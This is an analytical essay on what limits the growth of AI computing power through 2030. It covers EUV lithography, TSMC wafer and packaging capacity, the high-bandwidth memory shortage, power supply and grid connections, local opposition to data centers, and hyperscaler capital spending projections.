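Chipmakers build AI processors on wafers, thin discs of silicon 30 centimeters across, in factories called fabs. Some of the hardest of the thousands of steps use a lithography machine to project a circuit pattern onto the wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it. Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in March 2026 that ASML could make about 70 EUV machines a year. He expected 80 in 2027 and slightly more than 100 a year by 2030. According to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand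 capacity* (2026), ASML sold 17 EUV machines in the third quarter of 2026 for about $4.6 billion. That is close to the rate of 70 a year that Patel gave.

ASML can't expand quickly because its suppliers can't. Inside each machine, lasers hit droplets of tin to produce the light, and about 18 nearly perfect mirrors direct it. Patel guesses that Zeiss, the German company that makes the mirrors, has fewer than a thousand people working on them. ASML assembles each machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer and puts it back together, which takes many months.

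Epoch AI estimates that TSMC, in Taiwan, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced processor wafers. The industry names each manufacturing generation after a length in nanometers (nm), and in 2026 the main AI chips are moving from the 5nm family to 3nm. A new chip factory, or fab, takes two to three years to build. ABC15's *TSMC accelerates critical chip production in Arizona. Here's the new timeline* reports that TSMC had already finished the building for its second Arizona fab but didn't expect volume production until the second half of 2027. *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026), a Chinese report on TSMC's October results, reports that the company has nearly 20 plants under construction. TSMC plans three more 3nm fabs and expects to double its 2nm output in 2027.

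The next step is advanced packaging. TSMC's method, CoWoS, places the processor and its memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring. TSMC could package about 70,000 wafers a month this way at the end of 2025, up from roughly 15,000 two years earlier. TechSoda's *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity* (2026) cites a forecast of 120,000 to 140,000 a month by the end of 2026. Packaging lines are simpler than fabs and quicker to add, and TSMC can send some of the work to other companies.

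The memory beside the processor is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips. Three companies make it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn then mount the finished chips on circuit boards, many of which come from China, and build the boards into servers. This last step has caused less trouble than the earlier ones.

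### Why the bottleneck moves

The scarcest part limits how many chips can be shipped. A chip designer with plenty of processors but no memory to put beside them, for example, can't ship anything. Suppliers then expand production of the scarce part until another one runs short.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks the components used by the four largest American designers of AI chips: Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD. In late 2024 and early 2025 they used nearly all of TSMC's capacity for CoWoS packaging. TSMC expanded that capacity, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) became the constraint. Over 2025 as a whole, the four companies took more than 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM, but only about 12% of its 3nm to 5nm wafers. The rest of those wafers went into phones, laptops and other products, so AI companies could get more by outbidding phone makers.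 AI chip production could therefore grow much faster than the number of fabs.

AI companies can now gain much less by outbidding other buyers for wafers. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, SemiAnalysis, 2026) forecasts that chips for AI will take just under 60% of TSMC's 3nm wafers in 2026 and 86% in 2027. (These shares aren't directly comparable with the 12%, because they leave out 5nm wafers and include the ordinary processors and networking chips in AI data centers.) Raising AI's share from 60% to 86% provides 43% more wafers without any new factory. Raising it from 86% to 100% would provide only another 16%.

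After that, growth has to come from better chips or new capacity. Dagens PS's *Chipjätten bygger jättefabriker* reports that TSMC is converting some 5nm lines to 3nm. But Nvidia's Blackwell chips come from the 5nm family, so some of the converted lines may already have been making AI chips. TSMC is also short of cleanrooms, the filtered-air halls that house chipmaking machines. Chiam and colleagues expected the shortage to keep TSMC from meeting demand for two years, even with its 3nm lines running above nominal capacity.

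### The memory shortage of 2026

AI processors need HBM because they spend much of their time waiting for data. A stack of HBM4, the newest kind, has 2,048 data connections, each carrying about 10 billion bits a second, for a total of roughly 2.5 trillion bytes a second. Ordinary memory along the same length of chip edge would deliver at most about 0.13 trillion bytes a second. The podcast's host suggested that AI agents could use slower, more plentiful memory when nobody is waiting for their results. Patel doubted it, because customers pay the most for speed and slower memory would leave expensive processors idle.

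HBM and ordinary memory are made of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, but HBM uses about three times as much wafer area per bit. Chiam and colleagues expect the ratio to approach four with HBM4. Each extra gigabyte of HBM therefore takes up wafer area that could have made three or four gigabytes of memory for phones and laptops. Patel said the price of DRAM had risen from $3 or $4 a gigabyte to about $12 by March 2026, which raised the cost of the memory in an iPhone from about $50 to about $150. He expected prices to double again. In October, Samsung forecast a quarterly operating profit more than 780% higher than a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026).

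The memory shortage began after a glut, when memory makers lost money in 2023 and stopped building fabs. Prices did not reflect demand from AI until 2025. The companies then needed another three to six months to start construction, and a memory fab takes about two years to build. Patel therefore expected no meaningful new capacity until late 2027 or 2028, and Epoch AI also expects memory to remain a bottleneck through 2027. Customers are so short of memory that they have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including the EUV machines.

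Falling sales of phones and laptops will free only limited capacity for making HBM. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 25% fall in consumer shipments would free ordinary memory equal to nearly 80% of the HBM that customers want in 2026. But HBM takes three to four times as much wafer area for the same amount of memory, so those wafers would meet only 20 to 27% of HBM demand. Their main forecast is a fall of just 10 to 15%, which they think memory makers have already planned for. Ordinary memory has also become about as profitable as HBM, so makers have less reason to switch.

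### What one gigawatt of chips requires

Patel estimated that filling a one-gigawatt data center with Nvidia's Rubin chips takes about 55,000 3nm wafers, 6,000 5nm wafers and 170,000 DRAM wafers. Each 3nm wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, which makes 1.1 million passes. The 5nm and DRAM wafers bring the total to roughly 2 million.

He assumed that an EUV machine processes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, or about 590,000 passes a year. Making enough chips for a one-gigawatt data center would therefore occupy about three and a half machines for a year. Together, those machines cost about $1.2 billion, compared with roughly $50 billion for the data center. AI companies could easily pay much more for them, but Zeiss couldn't quickly train more specialists, even with the money.

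The figure of 55,000 wafers per gigawatt is consistent with another SemiAnalysis estimate. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a quarter of the 437,000 3nm wafers intended for smartphones in 2026 would make about 700,000 more Rubin chips. At that rate, 55,000 wafers would make about 350,000 chips, and a one-gigawatt data center would have a plausible 2.8 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the networking and cooling. A quarter of the world's 3nm phone wafers would therefore fill only two such data centers.

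Patel expects chipmakers to have about 700 EUV machines by 2030, including the 250 to 300 they already owned and those ASML will sell from 2026 on. At three and a half machines per gigawatt, they could make 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year if they made nothing else. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has talked about adding a gigawatt a week by 2030, which would take about a quarter of that capacity. Patel thinks cleanrooms will be the main limit in 2026 and 2027, and EUV machines from 2028 or 2029.

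The most doubtful assumption is the rate of 75 wafers an hour. Wccftech's *ASML set to boost chip output by ramping EUV power* gives 220 an hour for current machines, and 330 with a stronger light source that ASML is developing. Real production is slower than these ratings because demanding layers need a longer exposure. But at an average of 150 an hour, the ceiling would be 400 gigawatts rather than 200. Patel left out improvements in the machines to keep the calculation simple.

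Chipmakers could also make AI chips in older 7nm fabs, which can work without EUV. Patel thinks this could happen if demand is strong enough, but the chips would use more power and lose time passing data to one another. He argues that raw speed understates the gap between chip generations, and said that Nvidia's Blackwell runs some models about 20 times as fast as the previous generation, Hopper. But Nvidia makes both on the same family of processes, so the example also shows how much designers can gain without a finer process. Patel accepts that some of those gains would carry over to 7nm.

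### Will the suppliers build enough?

Chipmakers have good reasons to be careful, because a fab costs almost as much to own when it is half empty and many past booms ended badly. In Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, the AI policy researcher Lennart Heim says TSMC would go bankrupt if it built a factory without customers and used less than 80% of it. That is surely an exaggeration, given TSMC's profits, but it explains the caution. According to Chiam and colleagues, TSMC's capital spending didn't pass its previous peak until 2025, more than two years into the AI boom. Patel says that when wafers are short, TSMC prefers to give them to makers of ordinary processors, whose sales it considers steadier. He also says each supplier in the chain plans for somewhat less than its customer asked for, so the caution builds up.

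TSMC has become more willing to spend in 2026. In January it budgeted $52 to $56 billion in capital spending for the year, with 70 to 80% going to advanced processes, according to MarketBeat's *Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). It raised the budget to between $60 and $64 billion in July and kept it there in October. S&P Global (2026) reports that TSMC's shares fell after the July increase as investors focused on the extra spending. By July, TSMC needed 1.9 times as much equipment as it had originally estimated, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC fab equipment demand nearly doubles in six months*. It also plans to spend more from 2026 to 2028 than in the previous three years, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

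ASML is confident that it won't hold chipmakers back. It could meet only about half of demand during the Covid-era chip shortage, but has since prepared extra capacity and is now bringing it into use, according to Bits&Chips' *ASML determined not to be a bottleneck again in the chip upswing*. But by October it expected orders to exceed what it could make in both 2027 and 2028, and some customers wanted to reserve machines for 2029 and 2030. Its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told Reuters journalist Sterling that the market would be short of supply "for quite a while".

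The upward revisions are good evidence that suppliers will respond to demand, but most of what they decided to build in 2026 won't produce chips until 2028 or later. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in October that he couldn't tell whether the gap between supply and demand would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their orders while TSMC expanded. Exame's *TSMC tem lucro recorde com IA* (2026) reports that he also said that month that TSMC was being prudent in its plans for 2027. If the biggest buyers cut back, suppliers could quickly become cautious again.

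### How fast output could grow

Packaging capacity grew by a factor of about 1.9 in 2025 and should do so again in 2026. If chip performance per unit of area also improves by a factor of 1.35 a year, as Dean assumed, the computing power produced grows about 2.5 times a year, the same rate as recent sales. Packaging could perhaps sustain that pace, but the memory shortage makes it doubtful for 2027.

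TSMC's forecast implies slightly slower growth. In January the company expected its revenue from AI processors to grow 55 to 60% a year from 2024 to 2029. Computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of 1.35 to 1.5 a year, depending on the period, so total computing power would grow by a factor of 2.1 to 2.4 a year. Higher wafer prices would make actual growth slower, but TSMC made this forecast before it raised its spending.

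Patel's lithography estimate gives a rough ceiling on chip production in 2030. OpenAI added about a million H100e per gigawatt in 2025, and its fleet's computing power per gigawatt has risen by about a third each year. If that growth continues, a gigawatt of new chips in 2030 will provide about 4.3 million H100e. The table compares the resulting output with the 13 million H100e that the industry added in 2025. The comparison assumes that a gigawatt of future chips needs as much lithography as a gigawatt of Rubin.

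| Share of EUV capacity used for AI in 2030 | AI chips made in 2030 (gigawatts) | Computing power (million H100e) | Average growth per year from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 67 | 290 | 1.9× |
| Half | 100 | 430 | 2.0× |
| All | 200 | 860 | 2.3× |

Growth of 2.5 times a year until 2030 would require about 295 gigawatts of chips that year, nearly one and a half times Patel's ceiling. ASML's stronger light source would make its machines faster by about the same factor, but every machine would need it, and there would be no capacity left to make chips for phones. Growth therefore looks unlikely to continue at the recent rate unless the machines already run much faster than Patel assumed or chip designs improve faster than they have. A little over 2 times a year is a more reasonable central estimate, with a plausible range of 1.8 to 2.5.

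Even at the slower rate of 2.1 times a year, the industry would have sold about a billion H100e in total by the end of 2030, compared with about two billion at 2.5 times. At the faster rate it would have passed a billion in early 2030, so the slowdown delays that total by less than a year. Epoch AI's 2024 study of scaling had a central estimate of 100 million H100e available for training by 2030, about a tenth of the slower total. Some of the chips could still sit idle for lack of power.

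### Taiwan and export controls

None of these estimates allows for a disaster in Taiwan. A war, a blockade or a severe earthquake there could stop most of the world's production of advanced processors. Labs could keep using their existing chips, but total computing power would barely grow until other fabs made up the loss. TSMC plans to invest $265 billion in Arizona, according to The Business Times' *TSMC posts 6th straight quarter of record profit* (2026), and its first fab there already makes 4nm chips. But it is putting 13 of its new plants in Taiwan, and it says fabs cost four to five times as much to build in the United States. Samsung and Intel also make advanced chips, but on a much smaller scale.

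Export controls have so far affected who gets the chips more than how many the world makes. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped about 7 million stacks of HBM to Chinese customers in December 2024, just before new American rules closed that market. American chip designers then used nearly all the supply. The controls do reduce total output by keeping EUV machines out of China, whose 7nm fabs rely on older ASML equipment. Patel expects China to have working EUV machines of its own by 2030, but not to make them in large numbers, so Chinese fabs probably won't relieve the shortage this decade.

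## Can enough electricity be supplied?

A chip is useless until it is in a data center with enough electricity to run it. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025 supported about 1.74 million H100e, or roughly 1.1 kilowatts each. AI processors use about 40% of the power in an AI data center, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. The rest goes to networking, cooling and other parts of the servers.

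### From chips to gigawatts

OpenAI would need 19 gigawatts to run ten times as much computing power at the same efficiency. But newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI found that energy efficiency has improved by 40% a year for leading AI chips and by 26% a year for a broader set of chips. The efficiency of OpenAI's whole fleet improved by about a third a year between 2023 and 2025. The table shows how much power OpenAI would need after a tenfold increase in computing power, depending on how fast efficiency improves and how long the increase takes.

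| Efficiency gain per year | Tenfold in 1.7 years (4× a year) | Tenfold in 2.5 years (2.5× a year) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19 GW | 19 GW |
| 26% | 13 GW | 11 GW |
| 33% | 12 GW | 9 GW |
| 40% | 11 GW | 8 GW |

If energy efficiency improves at OpenAI's rate, ten times the computing power takes five or six times the electricity. If computing power grows more slowly, reaching the same total takes less electricity, because more efficient chips become available in the meantime. Physics limits how little energy each operation can use, but chips are unlikely to reach that limit this decade.

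The plans for Stargate, a group of seven US sites that OpenAI is developing with Oracle and SoftBank, fit this trend. Epoch AI estimates that the sites will have over 9 gigawatts of capacity, enough for 20 million H100e, which is about 0.45 kilowatts per H100e. If energy efficiency improves by a third a year, it would take about three years for the power needed per H100e to fall from 1.1 kilowatts to that level.

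If worldwide chip sales grow 2.1-fold each year, the industry will have sold about a billion H100e by the end of 2030. A gigawatt would by then run about 3.9 million H100e, so running all of them would take around 260 gigawatts. The world's AI data centers had about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

### What the projections assume

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American research body for the power industry, worked with Epoch AI to forecast how much power single training runs will need. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) concludes that the largest runs of 2030 will probably draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. The forecast divides the growth in training compute, 4 to 5 times a year, by the growth in chip efficiency and in the length of runs. For example, if compute grows 4.5 times a year, efficiency 1.4 times and length 1.15 times, power grows about 2.8 times a year. The researchers'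 range was 2.2 to 2.9 times a year, and the lower figure is the historical rate.

They didn't model whether anyone could supply that much power. They also assumed that training runs would keep growing, which has been doubtful since Grok 4. For all AI uses together, they thought more than 100 gigawatts worldwide and more than 50 in the United States was plausible by 2030. The world had 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and would reach 100 by 2030 with growth of only 27% a year, so the 100-gigawatt figure now looks low.

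The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, is more cautious. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, it expects data centers of every kind to use 950 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2030, up from 485 in 2025. This would raise their average draw from 55 to 108 gigawatts. It expects consumption by AI-focused data centers to triple over the same period, growing about 25% a year. If computing power per watt also improves by a third each year, AI computing power multiplies by about 1.7 each year, or 13-fold in five years. At 2.1 times a year, the increase would be 41-fold.

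The IEA's projection therefore implies much less computing power than the chip factories could deliver. It also implies a sharp slowdown, since the agency's satellite tracking shows that AI data center capacity more than tripled in 18 months, a rate of more than doubling each year. The IEA kept its forecast close to the previous year's because of bottlenecks, including electricity and the memory shortage, and it sees room for faster growth after 2030. Its central case is probably too low for AI unless several of those bottlenecks get worse or investors pull back.

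### Power in the right place at the right time

The world used 28,600 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026), so data centers took less than 2% of it. The shortage is of firm capacity, which is power that a supplier can guarantee even when demand peaks. The business researcher Sampsa Samila, quoted in Live Science's *Computing power is no longer the AI bottleneck*, says firm capacity is missing "at the right place and the right time".

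A grid can have plenty of energy and still be unable to connect a new data center, because operators build for the few hours a year when demand is highest. In Texas, 42% of the main grid's capacity sat unused for half of 2024, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026). Before connecting a new power plant or data center, the operator simulates those peak hours. If the new connection would overload a line or a transformer, the operator identifies the upgrade needed, and the developer usually has to wait for it.

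American grid operators mostly handle connection requests in order of arrival and charge very little for them. Developers therefore file speculative requests, sometimes for the same project in several places. They have withdrawn 72% of the requests made since 2000. A withdrawal can force the operator to redo its studies of projects further back in the queue. The median new power plant waited less than 20 months for a connection in 2005 and 55 months in 2023.

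Mills (2026), in *Power is probably the forever bottleneck*, cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that about 2,600 gigawatts of proposed power plants and storage are still waiting to connect to the US grid, more than twice its existing capacity. Data centers wait in a separate queue. In December 2025 the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, had requests from large users for 226 gigawatts, according to Bousso (2026), in *US AI boom faces electric shock*. ERCOT's record demand was 85.9 gigawatts. Most of these projects will never be built, but ERCOT can't easily tell which ones.

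Equipment is the other cause of delay. *AI is going to run out of power* (Horton, 2026) says that high-voltage transformers, which manufacturers build to order, have recently taken five years or more to arrive. Large gas turbines also commonly take more than five years, and turbine orders rose 70% in 2025. With a five-year wait, equipment ordered now will arrive in late 2031.

Like memory makers, manufacturers of power equipment are slow to expand because they fear that demand will disappear. American companies added more than 200 gigawatts of power plants between 2000 and 2005, but new demand disappeared partway through. By 2005 the transformer maker ABB was closing factories and cutting a tenth of the staff in that business. Horton, a former British energy official, thinks the industry is right to fear a repeat.

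### Local opposition

A developer with equipment and a grid connection still needs permission to build, which became much harder to get in 2026. Goldman Sachs counted 86 American projects canceled or significantly delayed between January and October, and linked 76 directly to local opposition. Residents worry about electricity bills, water, noise and pollution from gas turbines. In Virginia, which has more data centers than anywhere else, voter support for them fell from 69% in 2023 to 35%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Local political revolts threaten to derail US data center projects*.

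Opposition to data centers grew during the year. Cancellations doubled in the third quarter, halting about $64 billion of planned investment (McLaren 2026, *Data center cancellations double*). By August, in most states, at least one city or county had moved to pause construction (Aton 2026, *Coming to a county near you*). By the day after the November elections, voters had chosen tighter control in 46 of the 47 local ballot measures on data centers decided in 2026 (Greenwood 2026, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*). New York has a statewide moratorium, and Memphis, where Colossus 1 stands, has a temporary pause.

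Canceling a project doesn't necessarily reduce the total computing power that gets built, because developers propose more sites than they need and can go elsewhere. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers 1H26* (2026) counted 84 new proposals worldwide for sites above 100 megawatts in the first half of the year, and planned capacity stayed at historic levels. But moving gets harder if the next county has already restricted data centers. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes local and state governments adopting restrictions before any developer has proposed a project.

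### Buying a way around the grid

AI companies can afford to pay a lot for electricity. Running one gigawatt for a year takes 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, which would cost $1.4 billion at the average American household price of 16 cents. A one-gigawatt data center with its chips costs roughly $50 billion, or $10 billion a year if the owner spreads it over five years. Doubling the price of electricity would therefore raise the total yearly cost by only about 12%, while leaving the chips idle for a year would waste $10 billion.

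A lack of power may not stop the build-out. Epoch AI's December 2025 article *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* argues that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. *The real bottleneck*, a blog post that cites the article, adds that companies spending enormous sums on chips will pay extra for reliable electricity.

The quickest option so far has been on-site gas turbines. When Colossus 1 opened in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 megawatts from the grid, so xAI installed 422 megawatts of turbines instead of waiting. By February 2026, the consultancy Cleanview had found plans for 46 data centers to have their own power plants, mostly gas, with a combined capacity of 56 gigawatts, or about 30% of all planned American data center capacity.

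The IEA expects far less of this to happen, about 15 to 27 gigawatts worldwide by 2030. Only around a fifth of the American projects it tracks by satellite had begun clearing land or building. An isolated site also needs spare generators, because it has no grid to fall back on and its load can swing by more than half within a second. The IEA estimates the extra capacity at 30 to 70%, so a one-gigawatt data center would need 1.3 to 1.7 gigawatts of generation, which makes the turbine shortage worse.

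Solar panels and batteries are quicker to obtain. In Texas, panels produce about a fifth of their rated output on average, so supplying a steady kilowatt takes about 5 kilowatts of panels, plus perhaps 18 kilowatt-hours of batteries for the night. If the panels cost $1 a watt installed and the batteries $100 a kilowatt-hour, the total is $6,800, compared with $50,000 for the data center and chips that use the kilowatt. The data center would also need some backup power for long cloudy spells. Horton accepts that this could work at 100 megawatts, but not at a gigawatt, because he thinks a private network of that size would still need the high-voltage transformers. But labs can spread most of their work, including training, over many smaller sites.

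Data centers could also use the grid's spare capacity if they agreed to cut back at peak times. A Duke University study found that the existing American system could power massive additions of data centers on this basis, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *America May Not Need a Massive Energy Build-Out*. If a site gave up 0.25% of its yearly electricity, equal to 22 hours at full power, idle chips would cost the owner about $25 million a year, on the figures above. Batteries that could cover all 22 hours at once would cost about $2.2 billion, or 4% of the price of the data center.

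Flexible connections are the most promising option because they need the least new equipment, though a crowded local power line can still rule out a particular site. Grid operators are starting to insist on them. PJM, the largest American grid operator, announced plans in January 2026 to make large users either supply their own power or accept cuts to their supply.

### How the optimists' case held up in 2026

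Developers have built very large sites quickly. Epoch AI (2025) found that a gigawatt-scale data center can take two years or less to build, and xAI aimed to get Colossus 2 to a gigawatt in 12 months. Quartz (2026) reported in May that Epoch AI expected five sites to reach a gigawatt that year.

By early November three of these sites had probably reached one gigawatt. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site at 1,037 megawatts, Colossus 2 at 946 and Stargate's site in Abilene, Texas, at 824. These figures cover only the computing hardware. Adding Epoch AI's usual allowance of 20% to 40% for cooling and other overheads brings each site to between 1.1 and 1.4 gigawatts. Any one of these estimates could be wrong by more than that allowance.

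Many other projects fell behind schedule. Only a third of the 12 gigawatts of American campuses planned for 2026 were under construction, according to a Bloomberg count that Horton cites. Tom's Hardware reported in the spring that half of all planned American data centers had been delayed.

Epoch AI's thesis holds up fairly well against this, at least for the leading labs. Buyers competed for memory and wafers throughout 2026, whereas chips would have piled up without power if electricity had been the tightest limit. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*, OpenAI has already contracted for 10 gigawatts in the United States, a goal it had set for 2029, although signing a contract is far from having a running data center. The same article reports that OpenAI paused a British project because of high energy costs, so there are limits to what companies will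 pay for energy in some places.

The case that enough electricity can be supplied is weaker for 2028 and later. According to Epoch AI, the power capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If that pace continued from Colossus 2's 946 megawatts in June 2026, the largest site would have over 4.5 gigawatts by May 2028. The largest one planned for that date, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, will have about 2.3 gigawatts. Epoch AI lists only projects already under construction, and a fast builder could still start a larger one in 2027. More efficient chips will also make up some of the difference. Even so, to reach 260 gigawatts by the end of 2030, the world would have to add an average of 46 gigawatts a year, one and a half times its total AI capacity at the end of 2025. Developers would need to make routine use of workarounds that have served a few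 dozen sites.

### China, the Gulf and orbit

Electricity is less of a constraint in China than in the United States. China added 434 gigawatts of wind and solar in 2025, while the United States added 53 gigawatts of generation and storage, according to Tech Trenches' *China Built the Grid Under the AI War*. Even if the Chinese plants average a fifth of their rated output, that one year's additions could power nearly three times the world's AI capacity at the end of 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the technology analyst Rui Ma toured Chinese AI centers and got the impression that people there consider energy a "solved problem".

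China is short of chips. Huawei's Horinger site has about 7% of Colossus 2's computing power, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. It already had 150 megawatts in February, 16% of Colossus 2's power capacity, so it seems to need at least twice as much electricity for the same computing power. Cheap, plentiful electricity lets China use inefficient chips, but it doesn't make up for how few chips its factories produce.

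The Gulf states have energy and capital, and want to attract foreign developers. Epoch AI lists plans for a 5-gigawatt campus in the United Arab Emirates by 2030 and a 1.5-gigawatt one at Neom in Saudi Arabia. The war in Iran has made these plans riskier. The IEA notes that combatants have targeted data centers. Epoch AI judged in April that a long closure of the Strait of Hormuz probably wouldn't derail the growth of computing power but could disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

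Developers are already looking beyond the United States. North America's share of the power in new proposals for giant data centers fell from 80% in 2025 to 64% in the first half of 2026, according to Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers* (2026). If American grid operators and counties turn projects away, developers will build some of the computing power elsewhere, though probably later.

Google is exploring data centers in orbit, where a satellite in the right orbit gets almost constant sunlight and needs no grid connection or zoning permit. But supplying a gigawatt would take about 3 square kilometers of solar panels, assuming they convert a quarter of the 1.36 kilowatts per square meter that sunlight delivers in space. All of that power ends up as heat, and with no air or water to carry it away, the satellites would also need about a square kilometer of radiators at room temperature.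 Rockets would have to lift the panels, radiators and chips, and repairs would be very hard. Orbital data centers are therefore unlikely to supply much computing power by 2030, and they would need the same scarce processors and memory as data centers on the ground.

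## Can the spending keep growing?

Developers can get around many shortages of chips and power by paying more, so the growth of compute also depends on how much companies and investors will put in. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent $31 billion on chips, buildings and other long-lived assets a decade ago and $359 billion in 2025, according to Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026). *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their planned spending for 2026 at $720 to $740 billion.

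### Spending times performance per dollar

The computing power that companies buy in a year equals the money they spend times the computing power each dollar buys. The growth rates therefore multiply:

growth of compute = growth of spending × growth of performance per dollar

Capital spending at the same four companies plus Oracle has grown 70% a year since the release of GPT-4, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release*. Performance per dollar has grown 49% a year. Multiplying 1.7 by 1.49 gives 2.5, which is also the factor by which the computing power of chips sold has grown each year.

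The close match is partly luck. The 70% includes spending that has little to do with AI, such as the third of Amazon's total that goes to businesses other than its cloud. Epoch AI also gives a range of 36% to 66% for the growth in performance per dollar, which would mean that compute grows by a factor of 2.3 to 2.8 a year.

Performance per dollar could improve more slowly over the next few years because memory has become so expensive. Memory makes up 63% of the component cost of AI chips, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. If performance per dollar improved by only 30% a year, closer to the longer historical trend, 70% more spending would buy 2.2 times as much compute.

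If performance per dollar keeps rising by 49% a year, fourfold annual growth in computing power, the recent pace at OpenAI, would require the industry's spending to grow by a factor of 4/1.49, or about 2.7, every year. The table shows each year's spending, starting from $1 trillion in 2027, with its share of world output in brackets. It also assumes that world output is $120 trillion in 2027 and grows by 5% a year. In the 2.1-fold column, which corresponds to the central estimate for chip production, spending grows by about 41% a year.

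| Year | Compute grows 2.1× a year | Compute grows 2.5× a year | Compute grows 4× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $1.0 trillion (0.8%) | $1.0 trillion (0.8%) | $1.0 trillion (0.8%) |
| 2028 | $1.4 trillion (1.1%) | $1.7 trillion (1.3%) | $2.7 trillion (2.1%) |
| 2029 | $2.0 trillion (1.5%) | $2.9 trillion (2.2%) | $7.2 trillion (5.4%) |
| 2030 | $2.8 trillion (2.0%) | $4.9 trillion (3.5%) | $19 trillion (14%) |
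| 2031 | $3.9 trillion (2.7%) | $8.4 trillion (5.7%) | $52 trillion (36%) |

After the first few years, an economy growing at its usual pace could not pay for the amounts in the last column, and chip factories could not supply them. Spending 2% of world output on AI in 2030 would be extraordinary but conceivable.

### The labs' share of the world's chips

The leading labs have so far grown faster than the industry by taking a larger share of its chips. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20% of the AI compute running at the end of 2025, and that the five labs with the most compute probably had less than half of the total. The rest ran other companies' models, recommendation systems and much else.

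In You's illustration, the two labs start with 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple their own each year while the world's total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year, reaching 84% after five years. But the world's total grew only about 2.6-fold in the past year. At that rate, the labs' share would grow 1.54-fold each year, and they would need every AI chip in the world in less than four years.

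They would run into trouble well before that. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Several of these companies have their own models to train, and they have already committed much of the compute they rent out under long-term contracts. A lab can buy out another user, as Anthropic did when it agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, but outbidding others gets expensive. The hourly price of renting a chip had already risen about 30% in 2026 by the time You wrote.

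Once the labs run out of chips to take from others, their compute can grow only as fast as the industry's. You thinks fourfold growth could continue past that point only if AI dramatically sped up the economy, which would give the industry far more money to spend. OpenAI's plans suggest a somewhat slower pace. It expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 by the end of the year, its power capacity will grow 2.5-fold a year from 2025, compared with threefold before.

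You doesn't expect progress to stop abruptly, because even constant spending adds chips every year, and each year's chips are better. Financial analysts expect spending to be nearly constant from 2027. Their consensus, in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, is $777 billion in 2026 and then $1.1 to $1.2 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030. If the computing power added each year grew 2.5-fold in 2026 and again in 2027, then only as fast as performance per dollar, the industry would have sold about 720 million H100e in total by the end of 2030, instead of the roughly one billion that chip production seems likely to allow. Total sales would pass a billion in 2031, or in 2032 if performance per dollar improved by only 30% a year.

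Analysts' long-range forecasts have been much too low before. In 2025 the research firm Dell'Oro expected the world's data center spending to reach $1 trillion by 2029. By April 2026 it expected spending to pass $1 trillion that year, according to Network World's *Hyperscaler backlogs show growing demand for AI infrastructure* (2026).

### Why bigger investments take longer

Investors could in theory pay for a thousandfold increase in compute all at once, but a mistake at that scale would be ruinous. In 2025 Epoch AI argued that they would instead fund smaller increases, using product releases to see what each one earns before paying for the next. The wait between increases gets longer as the sums grow, because larger projects need things that take longer to build.

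| Investment in compute | What the lab has to wait for | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | 6 months |
| About $3 billion | A new data center | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | A very large data center or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| About $30 billion | Major upgrades to a chip factory | 2 years |
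| About $300 billion | A new chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

Epoch AI's best guess was that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between the decision to invest and the finished product. At the time, OpenAI had compute worth over $15 billion, and that value was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would reach $1 trillion in a little over five years, around 2030. Taking the longer delays into account, Epoch AI expected it to reach $1 trillion around 2035.

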